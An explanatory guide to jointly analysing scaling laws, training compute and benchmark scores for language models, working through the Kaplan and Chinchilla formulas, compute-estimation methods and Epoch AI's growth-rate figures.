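# How scaling laws, training compute and benchmark progress relate: a guide to analysing them together

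## Three trends and the questions a joint analysis must answer

Large language models are computer programs that learn to predict text. Developers then tune them to answer questions, write code and carry out other tasks. Three kinds of record track how these models have improved. In scaling experiments, researchers train many models of different sizes and measure how the error falls as size increases. Compute databases list how much calculation went into training each published model. Benchmark records list models' scores on standard tests.

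Compute and test scores have both risen steeply. Developers also found better methods and data in the same years, and no single record shows how much of the gains came from these and how much came from extra compute. Analysts therefore combine the records for each model. If compute produced most of the gains, progress will slow when spending on chips slows, and developers who cannot afford the chips will stay behind. If methods produced most of the gains, smaller developers can catch up cheaply.

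### What each record holds and leaves out

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University set the pattern for scaling experiments in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained models ranging from 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, and recorded each model's loss.

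Loss is a model's average error in predicting text. It is calculated by taking minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging over a test text. A model that gave the right token a probability of one in twenty every time would have a loss of 3.0. As scale increases, loss flattens out before it reaches zero because text is never fully predictable. Researchers call the part that more scale can remove the reducible loss.

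A scaling law is a formula fitted to such measurements. In Kaplan and colleagues' version, ten times more compute lowers the loss by about 11%, provided the developer divides the compute well between a larger model and more data. (Researchers have since found a better division than theirs.) The formula includes model size, data and compute, but not time. It describes how one way of building models scales, so it doesn't cover methods developed later. Loss is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) lists several changes, including reinforcement learning and a different mix of training data, that can improve a model's work on real tasks without lowering its loss.

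Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Kaplan and colleagues' rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the model's prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. Meta's Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

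The research organisation Epoch AI keeps the largest public database of such figures. The database has publication dates for nearly all of its 3,731 models but training compute figures for only 1,429 (38%), because many developers do not publish the information needed to estimate them. The estimates also vary in precision, and Epoch AI marks them as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. The database has no field for benchmark scores, so a user can see that one model took a hundred times more compute than another but not which is better.

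Epoch AI's compute total is meant to add together pre-training, the large first training run on text and other data, and post-training, the later tuning. Post-training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good result. Only 7% of Epoch AI's records have a separate figure for fine-tuning.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and takes other scores from public leaderboards and developers' reports. Each benchmark is useful only for a short time because it saturates, meaning that models score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The current fit in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. The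 scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models' scores are meaningful.

The index uses only benchmark scores, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* rules out any assumption about release date, developer or compute, so comparing the index with compute isn't circular. But the index doesn't show why a score is higher. The cause may be a bigger training run, better data, better post-training, test questions that leaked into the training text, or even the way someone ran the test. For example, Anthropic reported 65% for its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs and attributed the gap to test settings.

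### The equation that joins them

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Frontier models here are the five with the most training compute at the time. Other studies define the frontier differently, so a joint analysis should state its definition. On an ordinary chart, fivefold yearly growth looks nearly flat at first and then almost vertical. On a logarithmic scale it is a straight line, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The natural logarithm (ln) of 5 is 1.61, so the logarithm of frontier compute rises by 1.61 each year. A factor of ten, or one order of magnitude, adds 2.30.

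Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined compute and capability with an equation that the rest of this analysis uses:

C = k ln F + b

C is a model's capability, measured on the ECI or a similar scale, and F is its training compute. (Kaplan and colleagues use C for compute instead.) The number k is the return to compute. A tenfold increase in F raises C by 2.30 × k, whatever the starting value of F. The number b represents the quality of the training recipe, which includes the architecture, data and training method but not the amount of compute.

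To get from single models to trends, let F and b change with time and hold k fixed. Differentiating both sides gives

dC/dt = k × d(ln F)/dt + db/dt

In words, yearly progress equals k times the yearly growth of ln F, plus the yearly change in b. Epoch AI's dashboard supplies two of the quantities. The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and ln F has been rising by 1.61, so

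14 = 1.61 k + yearly change in b

This is one equation with two unknowns. If recipes had not improved, k would have to be 8.7, or 20 ECI points for every tenfold increase in compute. If compute had no effect, recipes would account for all 14 points. The two trends also cover different periods, and the models with the most compute may not be the ones with the highest scores, so a proper estimate needs F and C for the same models.

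The equation also defines effective compute exactly. If a recipe improves from b₀ to b, a developer still using the old recipe could reach the same capability by multiplying training compute by exp((b − b₀)/k). That factor is the compute-equivalent gain, and effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by it. An improvement in b of 0.69 × k is equivalent to doubling compute. Algorithmic progress is the same factor measured per year, or how many times less training compute a fixed capability needs after a year of better methods or data. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses effective compute more broadly and also counts cheaper hardware. The equation above has no separate term for hardware because F counts operations, not the money spent on them.

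### Two explanations for the same lines

An invented example shows why rising compute and capability don't by themselves reveal how much of the capability gain comes from compute. Suppose one frontier model appears each year, compute grows tenfold a year, and capability rises by 10 points a year. We measure F in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, so that ln F is zero in the first year. One analyst attributes most of the gain to compute, crediting it with 8 points per tenfold increase (k = 3.47). Another attributes most of the gain to recipes and credits compute with only 4 points per tenfold increase (k = 1.74).

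| Year | Training compute | Capability | Compute-heavy account: k ln F + b | Recipe-heavy account: k ln F + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 100 | 0 + 100 | 0 + 100 |
| 1 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 110 | 8 + 102 | 4 + 106 |
| 2 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 120 | 16 + 104 | 8 + 112 |

Both accounts fit every observation exactly, and more years of the same trend would not show which is right. But in the compute-heavy account, better recipes cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 1.8 a year, while in the recipe-heavy account the factor is 32. A gap this wide is realistic, since Ho and colleagues' estimates of the yearly factor range from 1 to 50. If compute stopped growing after year 2 and recipes went on improving as before, the compute-heavy account would put next year's model at 122 and the recipe-heavy account at 126.

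We could decide between the two accounts by training one more model in year 2, a small one that uses that year's recipe but only 10²⁴ FLOP. The compute-heavy account predicts a score of 104, and the recipe-heavy account predicts 112. We can't distinguish the accounts from the frontier series because compute grew in step with recipe improvements, a statistical problem that also affects most of the real data.

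### Five questions

A joint analysis has to answer five questions, and a reader can judge a published one by looking for its answer to each.

1. How much does compute raise capability within one recipe? The answer is k, and the most direct evidence comes from a model family: models of different sizes trained with nearly the same recipe, so that F moves while b stays put. Ho and colleagues took their k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, which is thin support for a number on which everything else depends. A developer can gather more by training its own series. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits benchmark accuracy directly to training FLOP in this way. Raw percentages do not suit the straight line in the equation, since they flatten near 0 and 100. Analysts use a capability index instead,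 or convert a score p into its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no floor or ceiling.

2. Is that return stable across recipes and scales? The derivation above held k fixed. If a new recipe changes k, a further term appears, ln F times the yearly change in k, and progress no longer splits neatly into a compute part and a recipe part. On a chart of capability against ln F, a better b lifts the whole line, and every model saves the same factor of compute. A higher k tilts the line, and large models save more than small ones. Ho and colleagues assumed no tilt because they lacked the data to test for one, and they named this as the most crucial shortcoming of their method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports evidence that the tilt is real, with some innovations paying off more as compute grows.

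3. How fast does b rise? Nobody observes b directly. Analysts usually take it to be whatever improvement compute fails to explain, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens it to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists credit to productivity because capital and labour do not account for it. A residual collects mistakes along with real gains: errors in the compute estimates, training aimed at the benchmarks, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capability for 3% of the training compute. That looks like a huge jump in b, but only because the usual count leaves out the compute spent on the teacher. It also matters whose b an analysis follows. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret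 Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models and split the residual into a part common to all developers in a period, a part specific to each company, and a remainder for the single model. The remainder turned out to be large: one company can release two models that differ more than fortyfold in how efficiently they use compute.

4. Does b itself depend on compute? Researchers find better recipes by running experiments, and experiments use chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) builds this into a model of the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate. There, experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, and halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. The paper grants that the assumption is contestable. If it holds, however, the example above understates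 the role of compute in both accounts, because the 2 or 6 points a year from better recipes would shrink as well once compute stopped growing. The influence can also run the other way. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) points out that a company decides how much compute to spend after seeing, in small trials, how good its recipe is.

5. Does the joined model predict results it has not seen? A good fit to past data is weak evidence, as the two accounts in the table show. The usual check is to hide the later data, fit the model to the rest and compare. Ho and colleagues did this with the frontier capability trend, stopping the clock at the start of September 2024, and the line came out slightly too low for the following year. They had picked the date as a hard case, just before reasoning models arrived. But their check extended a line through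 time, with no F in it, so even a perfect result would have left k and b undetermined. To test the split between compute and recipes, an analyst needs to predict models whose compute departs from the trend, such as a small model trained late with a new recipe, or a frontier model from a year in which compute stopped growing.

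## What scaling-law experiments establish

Across successive frontier models, compute grew while training recipes improved. In a scaling experiment, the researcher sets each model's compute and keeps the recipe fixed, so a difference in loss between two models comes from the difference in scale. The result applies only to that recipe, that measure of error and the range of model sizes trained.

### Running the experiment

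The researcher first chooses the architecture, the training text and a rule for choosing settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's parameters. The researcher then trains dozens or hundreds of models with different numbers of parameters, N, and training tokens, D, measures each model's loss on text kept out of training, and fits a curve to the results.

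Compute follows from N and D. In symbols, Kaplan and colleagues' rule of six operations per parameter for each token is

F ≈ 6ND

The 6ND approximation leaves out most of the computation for attention, the part of a Transformer (the standard language-model architecture) that compares each token with the ones before it. Attention took little compute in Kaplan and colleagues' models, which processed 1,024 tokens at a time, but it takes more as the text gets longer. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) count attention explicitly because they consider 6ND unjustified for large models processing long texts. The error is tolerable for texts of ordinary length. For example, 6ND gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP for DeepMind's Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while DeepMind's own figure is 5.76 × 10²³.

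### Why two laws disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues studied how a developer with more compute should divide it between a larger model and more text. They found that the best model size grows as F^0.73, where F is training compute. With ten times the compute, the model should be about five times as large and the data only about twice as large. Developers followed this advice and built very large models, most of which were trained on about 300 billion tokens regardless of their size.

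Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer after training more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best division in three ways. One was to read off, from all the training curves, which model had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Another was to fix nine compute budgets and vary the model size within each. They also fitted a single formula to all the final losses:

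L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by finite data. The three methods give exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for how the best model size grows with compute, so size and data should grow about equally, each by a factor of roughly 3.2 for ten times the compute.

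To test this, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects, and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla also had a different optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters) and a slightly different mix of training text, which may explain some of the gap. This was the team's only comparison at that scale.

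Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan's team got its result wrong because it used the same learning-rate schedule for runs of every length. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) by reproducing Kaplan's result and then changing the method one step at a time. They analysed over 900 training runs on two web-text datasets.

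| Method, with changes made in sequence | Exponent for model size, RefinedWeb | Exponent for model size, OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' method | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Count the final layer's computation | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune settings for each model size, without decay | 0.50 | 0.52 |

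The final layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out understates compute by about 10% in the larger models and about 90% in the smallest. Kaplan's team also gave every model the same length of warm-up (the opening stretch of training, when the learning rate rises gradually), so a small model could reach its ideal stopping point before the warm-up ended. The fixed batch size (the number of tokens per update) also left small models with only a few hundred updates. Learning-rate decay, the cause first proposed, made little difference.

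Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached an overlapping explanation mostly through algebra. They started from the Chinchilla formula, dropped the embedding parameters (which store a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary) from the count, and simulated models of the sizes that Kaplan's team had used. The exponent rose to between 0.74 and 0.78. They therefore attribute the gap mainly to leaving embedding parameters out of the count at small scale. Porian and colleagues needed more corrections partly because they started from Kaplan's raw exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan's team had adjusted to 0.73 to account for batch size. Both studies support Chinchilla's near-equal division.

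All of these errors were largest in small models and shrank with scale, so they changed the slope of the fitted line. A similar bias can affect estimates of k, the return to compute, from a model family, because the same settings may not suit every model size equally well. If a developer tunes the settings for its largest model and reuses them for the small ones, the small ones will underperform and the estimate of k will be too high.

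### The corrected formula, worked through

One of Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods, the formula fit, implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas the other two methods, and Chinchilla itself, were near 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the original data from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula to 240 runs.

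They found two faults. The published paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best fit, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The early stop explained a suspiciously narrow uncertainty range as well: a range that tight would have required about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's team confirmed the fault. The new fit is

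L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The replication implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. But it read losses from colours, which is accurate only to about 0.01, and it excluded five runs with very little text per parameter, which the formula fitted badly.

The formula also shows how fast loss falls as compute grows. At a fixed F, a model that is 1% larger has to train on about 1% fewer tokens. The best division is the point where the gain from size equals the loss from having less text:

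αA/N^α = βB/D^β

This condition keeps the two penalty terms in constant proportion, so they shrink by the same factor as compute grows. Call that factor F^−γ. For the model term to shrink this fast, N must grow as F^(γ/α), and for the data term D must grow as F^(γ/β). But N times D is proportional to F, so the two exponents add up to one:

γ/α + γ/β = 1, and therefore γ = αβ/(α + β)

With the replicated values, γ = 0.3478 × 0.3658 / 0.7136 = 0.178, which matches the figure Pearce and Song give. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.178, or 0.66, cutting it by about a third. Halving it takes about 49 times the compute.

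For Chinchilla's own size and data, the model term is 0.082 and the data term is 0.075, so the reducible loss is 0.157 and the total loss is 1.974. Ten times the compute, divided well between model size and data, would bring the reducible loss to 0.104 and the total to 1.921. That improvement is a third of the reducible loss but less than 3% of the total, so a percentage is ambiguous unless the analyst states which loss it refers to. Kaplan and colleagues' formula has no E, so their 11% applies to total loss. Pearce and Song found that a formula without E fits small models well, because those models' losses are still far above E.

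Taking logarithms turns the result into the equation that joins compute and capability:

−ln(L − E) = γ ln F + constant

If capability is defined as minus the logarithm of reducible loss, k is 0.178 and the constant is b. Under this definition, an experiment has measured k directly. Converting this k into benchmark points takes another step, which introduces its own errors.

The calculation assumes that the developer divides compute optimally between model size and training data. Many developers deliberately train a smaller model on far more text than is optimal under the formula, because a smaller model costs less to run. By the 6ND rule, a model with 7 billion parameters and 14 trillion training tokens used exactly as much compute as Chinchilla. Its reducible loss under the formula is 0.214, which a well-balanced model could reach with about a sixth of the compute. An analyst who recorded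 only F, and not N and D as well, would mistakenly attribute the higher loss to a worse training recipe.

### When text runs short

D in the formula means text that the model has not seen before. All of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs made less than one full pass through their data. They projected that a model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters about 216 trillion. If the supply of text stops growing, extra compute can shrink only the model term. The replicated formula gives an idea of the cost:

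| Training compute, relative to Chinchilla | Reducible loss if text grows too | Reducible loss if text stays at 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| 10 | 0.104 | 0.112 |
| 100 | 0.069 | 0.092 |
| 1,000 | 0.046 | 0.083 |

The first tenfold increase in compute loses little. By the third increase, the gain has fallen from one third of the reducible loss to one tenth, and no amount of compute could bring the reducible loss below 0.075. The right-hand column is approximate because, as *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found, the formula is least accurate when model size and data are far out of balance.

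A developer can also train on the same text several times. Repeated text presumably helps less than new text, and a developer can always choose not to repeat it, so the true figures should lie between the two columns. The Chinchilla runs can't show where in that range they lie.

Kaplan and colleagues found that, with a fixed dataset, larger models stopped improving and began to overfit, learning peculiarities of the training text that don't help on other text. A model eight times as large needed about five times as much data to avoid this. Their formula did not fit the results when they cut the dataset to about 20 million tokens.

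Repetition may also distort the exponents. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported an exponent for model size of 0.578 on OpenWebText2, where Porian and colleagues got 0.52. DeepSeek attributed its result to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues suspect repetition, since the dataset holds only about 30 billion tokens. The number of distinct tokens in a model's training data is therefore worth recording separately from the total number processed.

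### Other text and other architectures

The rule for dividing compute between model size and training data carries over fairly well from one dataset to another. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their fixed-budget experiment on another web collection and on computer code, and again found that model size and data should grow about equally. Porian and colleagues got similar exponents on both of their datasets, although they had tuned their settings on only one.

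How fast loss falls with compute varies more between studies, and k depends on this rate. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.050, Porian and colleagues found about 0.1, and the Chinchilla replication gives 0.178. Ten times the compute removes a third of the reducible loss if the exponent is 0.178, but only a fifth if it is 0.1. The studies also differ in their text, model sizes and tuning, and Kaplan's formula has no floor, so the spread can't be attributed to the data alone. It is still a good reason not to apply k from one training recipe to another.

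Raw losses are even harder to compare. They depend on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, so a lower loss in one model family doesn't by itself mean a better model. Rankings within a family are more robust. Kaplan and colleagues trained models only on web pages linked from Reddit and also tested them on books and Wikipedia. Loss on the books and Wikipedia fell along with loss on the web pages, and the gap between them stayed nearly constant.

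The largest recent comparison of architectures is by Beck and colleagues, who trained 672 models, some of them Transformers and the rest xLSTMs, a design whose compute grows only in proportion to the length of the text. At equal compute, the xLSTM models had lower loss across almost five orders of magnitude, so in the terms used here xLSTM has the higher b on this measure. However, both architectures used a training recipe derived from an earlier xLSTM model, which may have suited xLSTM better. A lead at every scale also doesn't show whether the lead grows with compute.

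Within each architecture, the exponent stayed the same as the number of tokens per parameter rose from 22 to 2,200. Models trained on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends therefore still improve at a steady rate, provided all the models compared have the same ratio of tokens to parameters. This helps analysts who study published model families, since few developers follow the rule exactly.

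None of these experiments measures usefulness. Porian and colleagues' largest model had 901 million parameters, and they note that most of the abilities people care about don't appear in models that small. The formulas also cover only pre-training, so they can't be used to estimate the return to compute spent on reinforcement learning.

### How far the fits reach

Researchers fit scaling laws to models trained with little compute to predict how models trained with more will perform. This works when the extrapolation is short. Porian and colleagues fitted a curve to a tuned series of runs, then trained one model with about three times more compute than those runs, and its loss fell on the curve. Curves fitted to their badly tuned series extrapolated poorly.

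Extrapolating a scaling law far beyond its data is very uncertain, even when the fit looks excellent. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of training runs in the usual way, then searched for other parameter values that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these curves. Frontier compute is currently growing fivefold a year, so this gap is equivalent to 1.6 to 3.1 years of growth.

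The search was designed to find those extremes, so two ordinary fits would usually lie closer together. Part of the spread also comes from the standard fitting program, which often misses the best fit, but better fitting doesn't remove the problem. On an artificial dataset, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves within 1% of the best possible fitting error that still differed 75-fold in the compute needed. A curve with a high floor and a steep approach can look much like one with a low floor and a gentle approach until the models get large. Hoffmann and colleagues' original fit gave an E of 1.69 and a γ of 0.155, while the replication gave 1.82 and 0.178.

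The choice of formula adds to the uncertainty. The Chinchilla formula adds the two penalties together, which assumes that the benefit of more text does not depend on model size. Videau and colleagues found that increasing both together lowers loss by more than the sum of the separate effects. They raised the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power, which adds one parameter, and compared the two formulas on runs that were larger in both model size and data than any used for fitting. The average error fell from 5.2% to 0.7% on their own set of runs, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on an older set.

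At Chinchilla's scale, an error of 2.3% of total loss is 0.045, almost as large as the 0.053 reduction in loss from ten times the compute.

Tests of the 20-token rule have had mixed results. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in several ways and found that the recommendation still held. Videau and colleagues changed the formula itself, and at frontier compute their best ratio of tokens to parameters differed from the Chinchilla formula's by up to 100-fold. Besiroglu and colleagues had earlier found that their refit was compatible with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more. An analyst studying a frontier model should therefore use a range of values for k throughout the calculation, taken from all the curves and formulas that fit the small runs about equally well.

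## Estimating training compute and its growth

Scaling experiments give a range for k, the return to compute. To work out how much of a year's progress came from compute, an analyst also needs F, the training compute of each model, and how fast F grows. Few developers publish F, so analysts estimate it from the model's size and training data, or from the chips used for training.

### Two methods applied to one model

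The operation count estimates training compute as F ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. D includes repeats, so training on 1 trillion tokens three times gives a D of 3 trillion. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a fraction of their parameters, N is the number of parameters active on a single token.

The hardware estimate multiplies four quantities:

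F = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations per second it can perform in theory. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed a training run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend some of their time waiting for memory and for data from other chips. Large training runs typically reach 30% to 50%, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*.

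Meta published the inputs for both methods for its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B, which it trained on Nvidia's H100 chips.

| Method | Inputs | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Operation count | 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Hardware estimate | 30.84 million chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 38% to 43% utilisation | 4.2 to 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

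The hardware estimate is 10% to 25% higher than the operation count. The chip-hours may include interrupted work or later tuning, and 6ND leaves out most of the computation for attention. Without Meta's utilisation figures, an analyst who assumed 30% to 50% utilisation would get 3.3 to 5.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which still includes the operation count. Epoch AI prefers the operation count when its inputs are available, because the hardware estimate usually requires a guess about utilisation.

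Larger errors come from the number format. Chips work faster on less precise numbers, and an H100's peak speed is about twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. For MedBERT, a medical language model, the developers did not report the format or which of the chip's circuits they used, which alone could change the estimate by a factor of four. Epoch AI counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer who switches to a less precise format can raise F without buying more chips.

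### What closed developers leave to guesswork

Epoch AI compiled a list, current to about mid-2025, of 33 models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It rates only nine of the compute estimates as high-precision, and none of those is for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. For eight of the other models, it gives no figure, only an argument that they must have passed the threshold.

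The figure for OpenAI's GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is a hardware estimate based on secondhand reports. It corresponds to about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days at a third of their peak speed. For models about which even less is known, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the score of the model in question. Epoch AI tested the method by hiding known compute values. The method gave 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, about a third too low, and 4.6 times the true value for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2. The average error was a factor of 2.2.

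Training compute estimates made from benchmark scores are useless for studying how scores depend on compute, because making them requires assuming that relationship. Analysts should use the estimation method field in Epoch AI's database to remove these records before fitting anything.

Estimates for 2026 models are rougher still. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos took about 10²⁷ FLOP, based on the company's total compute. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which quotes the guess, found no reliable estimates for recent models. A calculation posted with *My picture of the present in AI* gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Its arithmetic is correct, but all its inputs are assumptions: 300 megawatts of chips, three months of training, 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation.

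Even a perfect value of F would cover only the final training run, leaving out failed runs and the experiments that led to the recipe. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research. Analysts also have no agreed rule for whether a distilled model's total should include the compute used to train its teacher, and this choice can change the total more than any error in utilisation.

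### Growth rates depend on which models count

Growth rates are more reliable than the compute estimates behind them, because an error that affects every model by the same factor cancels out. If every estimate were double the true value, ln F would rise just as fast. An error in only the newest model's estimate changes the growth rate, especially over a short period. Overstating that model's compute threefold multiplies the yearly growth factor by about 1.25 if the comparison spans five years, and by 3 if it spans one.

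Most of the rates below come from Epoch AI's analysis of data up to May 2024. The last row is its current figure.

| Models counted | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6 |
| Ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7 |
| Ten largest at release, without AlphaGo | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9 |
| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2 |
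| Ten largest language models at release | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3 |
| OpenAI's largest models | August 2017 to May 2024 | 5× | 3–10 |
| Google DeepMind's largest models | July 2012 to May 2024 | 5× | 4–6 |
| Meta's largest models | July 2015 to May 2024 | 7× | 5–10 |
| Five largest language models at release | Since 2020 | 5× | 4–6 |

A notable model is one with more than 1,000 citations, a record on a recognised benchmark, historical importance or many users, so the category includes both small and very large models. Notable language models show the fastest growth because they started small and caught up with the largest models in other fields around 2020. After that, growth among the ten largest language models fell by about half. Projecting the 9.5-fold rate forward would wrongly assume that the catch-up was still under way.

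The estimated growth rate also depends on the starting year. Growth among the ten largest models of any kind slowed around 2018, possibly because runs beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters. Two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's system for playing the board game Go, used far more compute than other models of their time, mostly to simulate games. Because they raise the starting point, including them lowers the estimated growth rate after 2018 from 4.2× to 3.3×.

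Estimating growth from only the largest training runs is riskier, because the result depends on which two models are compared. From GPT-3 in May 2020 (3 × 10²³ FLOP) to Google's Gemini Ultra in December 2023 (5 × 10²⁵ FLOP), the compute used in the largest run grew about 4.3-fold a year. From Gemini Ultra to xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025 (4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP), it grew more than sixfold a year.

For a joint analysis with benchmarks, the difference between the largest models and the best ones is more serious. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its compute. Even a full threefold rise over that period is only 1.6-fold a year, while the largest runs grew fivefold a year. In natural logarithms, these rates are at most 0.44 and 1.61 a year. An analyst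 who pairs the best benchmark scores with the compute of the largest models would therefore attribute more than three times as much of the gain to compute as they should, whatever the value of k. The 0.44 is approximate because the compute figures for many of those top models are guesses. Pairing F and C model by model avoids the mismatch, but the analyst must then drop any model for which either is missing.

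### Whether growth has slowed since 2024

The fivefold growth rate on Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026, covers the whole period since 2020, so a recent slowdown would take time to show up in it. The dashboard has no separate rate for the years since 2024.

The public data are too thin to show whether growth in training compute has slowed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. The largest run with a published estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, only slightly more than Grok 3. That could mean that the largest runs stopped growing, or that developers did not disclose bigger ones. The guess of 10²⁷ FLOP for Claude Mythos, if right, fits the slower end of the long-term trend. Starting from GPT-3, compute growing fourfold a year would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in spring 2026, while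 fivefold growth would reach it in mid-2025.

Short windows are weak evidence even when the data are better. When Epoch AI fitted only the notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, it estimated 4.4-fold growth a year with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 11.8, which is too wide to rule out a halving of the growth rate.

Growth in training compute may be slowing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes a pause in very large pre-training runs to a shortage of chips and to cheaper ways of improving models. In May 2025 Redwood Research expected future growth of about 3.5-fold a year, the product of growth in spending (2.6×) and growth in computation per dollar (1.35×). This estimate excludes growth in the length of training runs, which Redwood Research did not expect to continue.

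### More chips, longer runs, faster hardware

The hardware formula also shows where the growth came from. Epoch AI fitted a trend to each part of the formula, using the 63 models since 2018 that were among the ten largest when released and excluding fine-tuned versions of earlier models. Because the parts multiply, each part's percentage share of the growth must be calculated using logarithms.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of growth |
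|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | 41% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

The first share, for example, is ln 1.69 = 0.52 divided by the sum of the three logarithms, 1.29. The three rates multiply to 3.6× a year, below the 4.2× that Epoch AI measured directly for these models. The gap arises because different models lack different pieces of information. When Epoch AI used only models with all three pieces, the product grew 4.3× a year.

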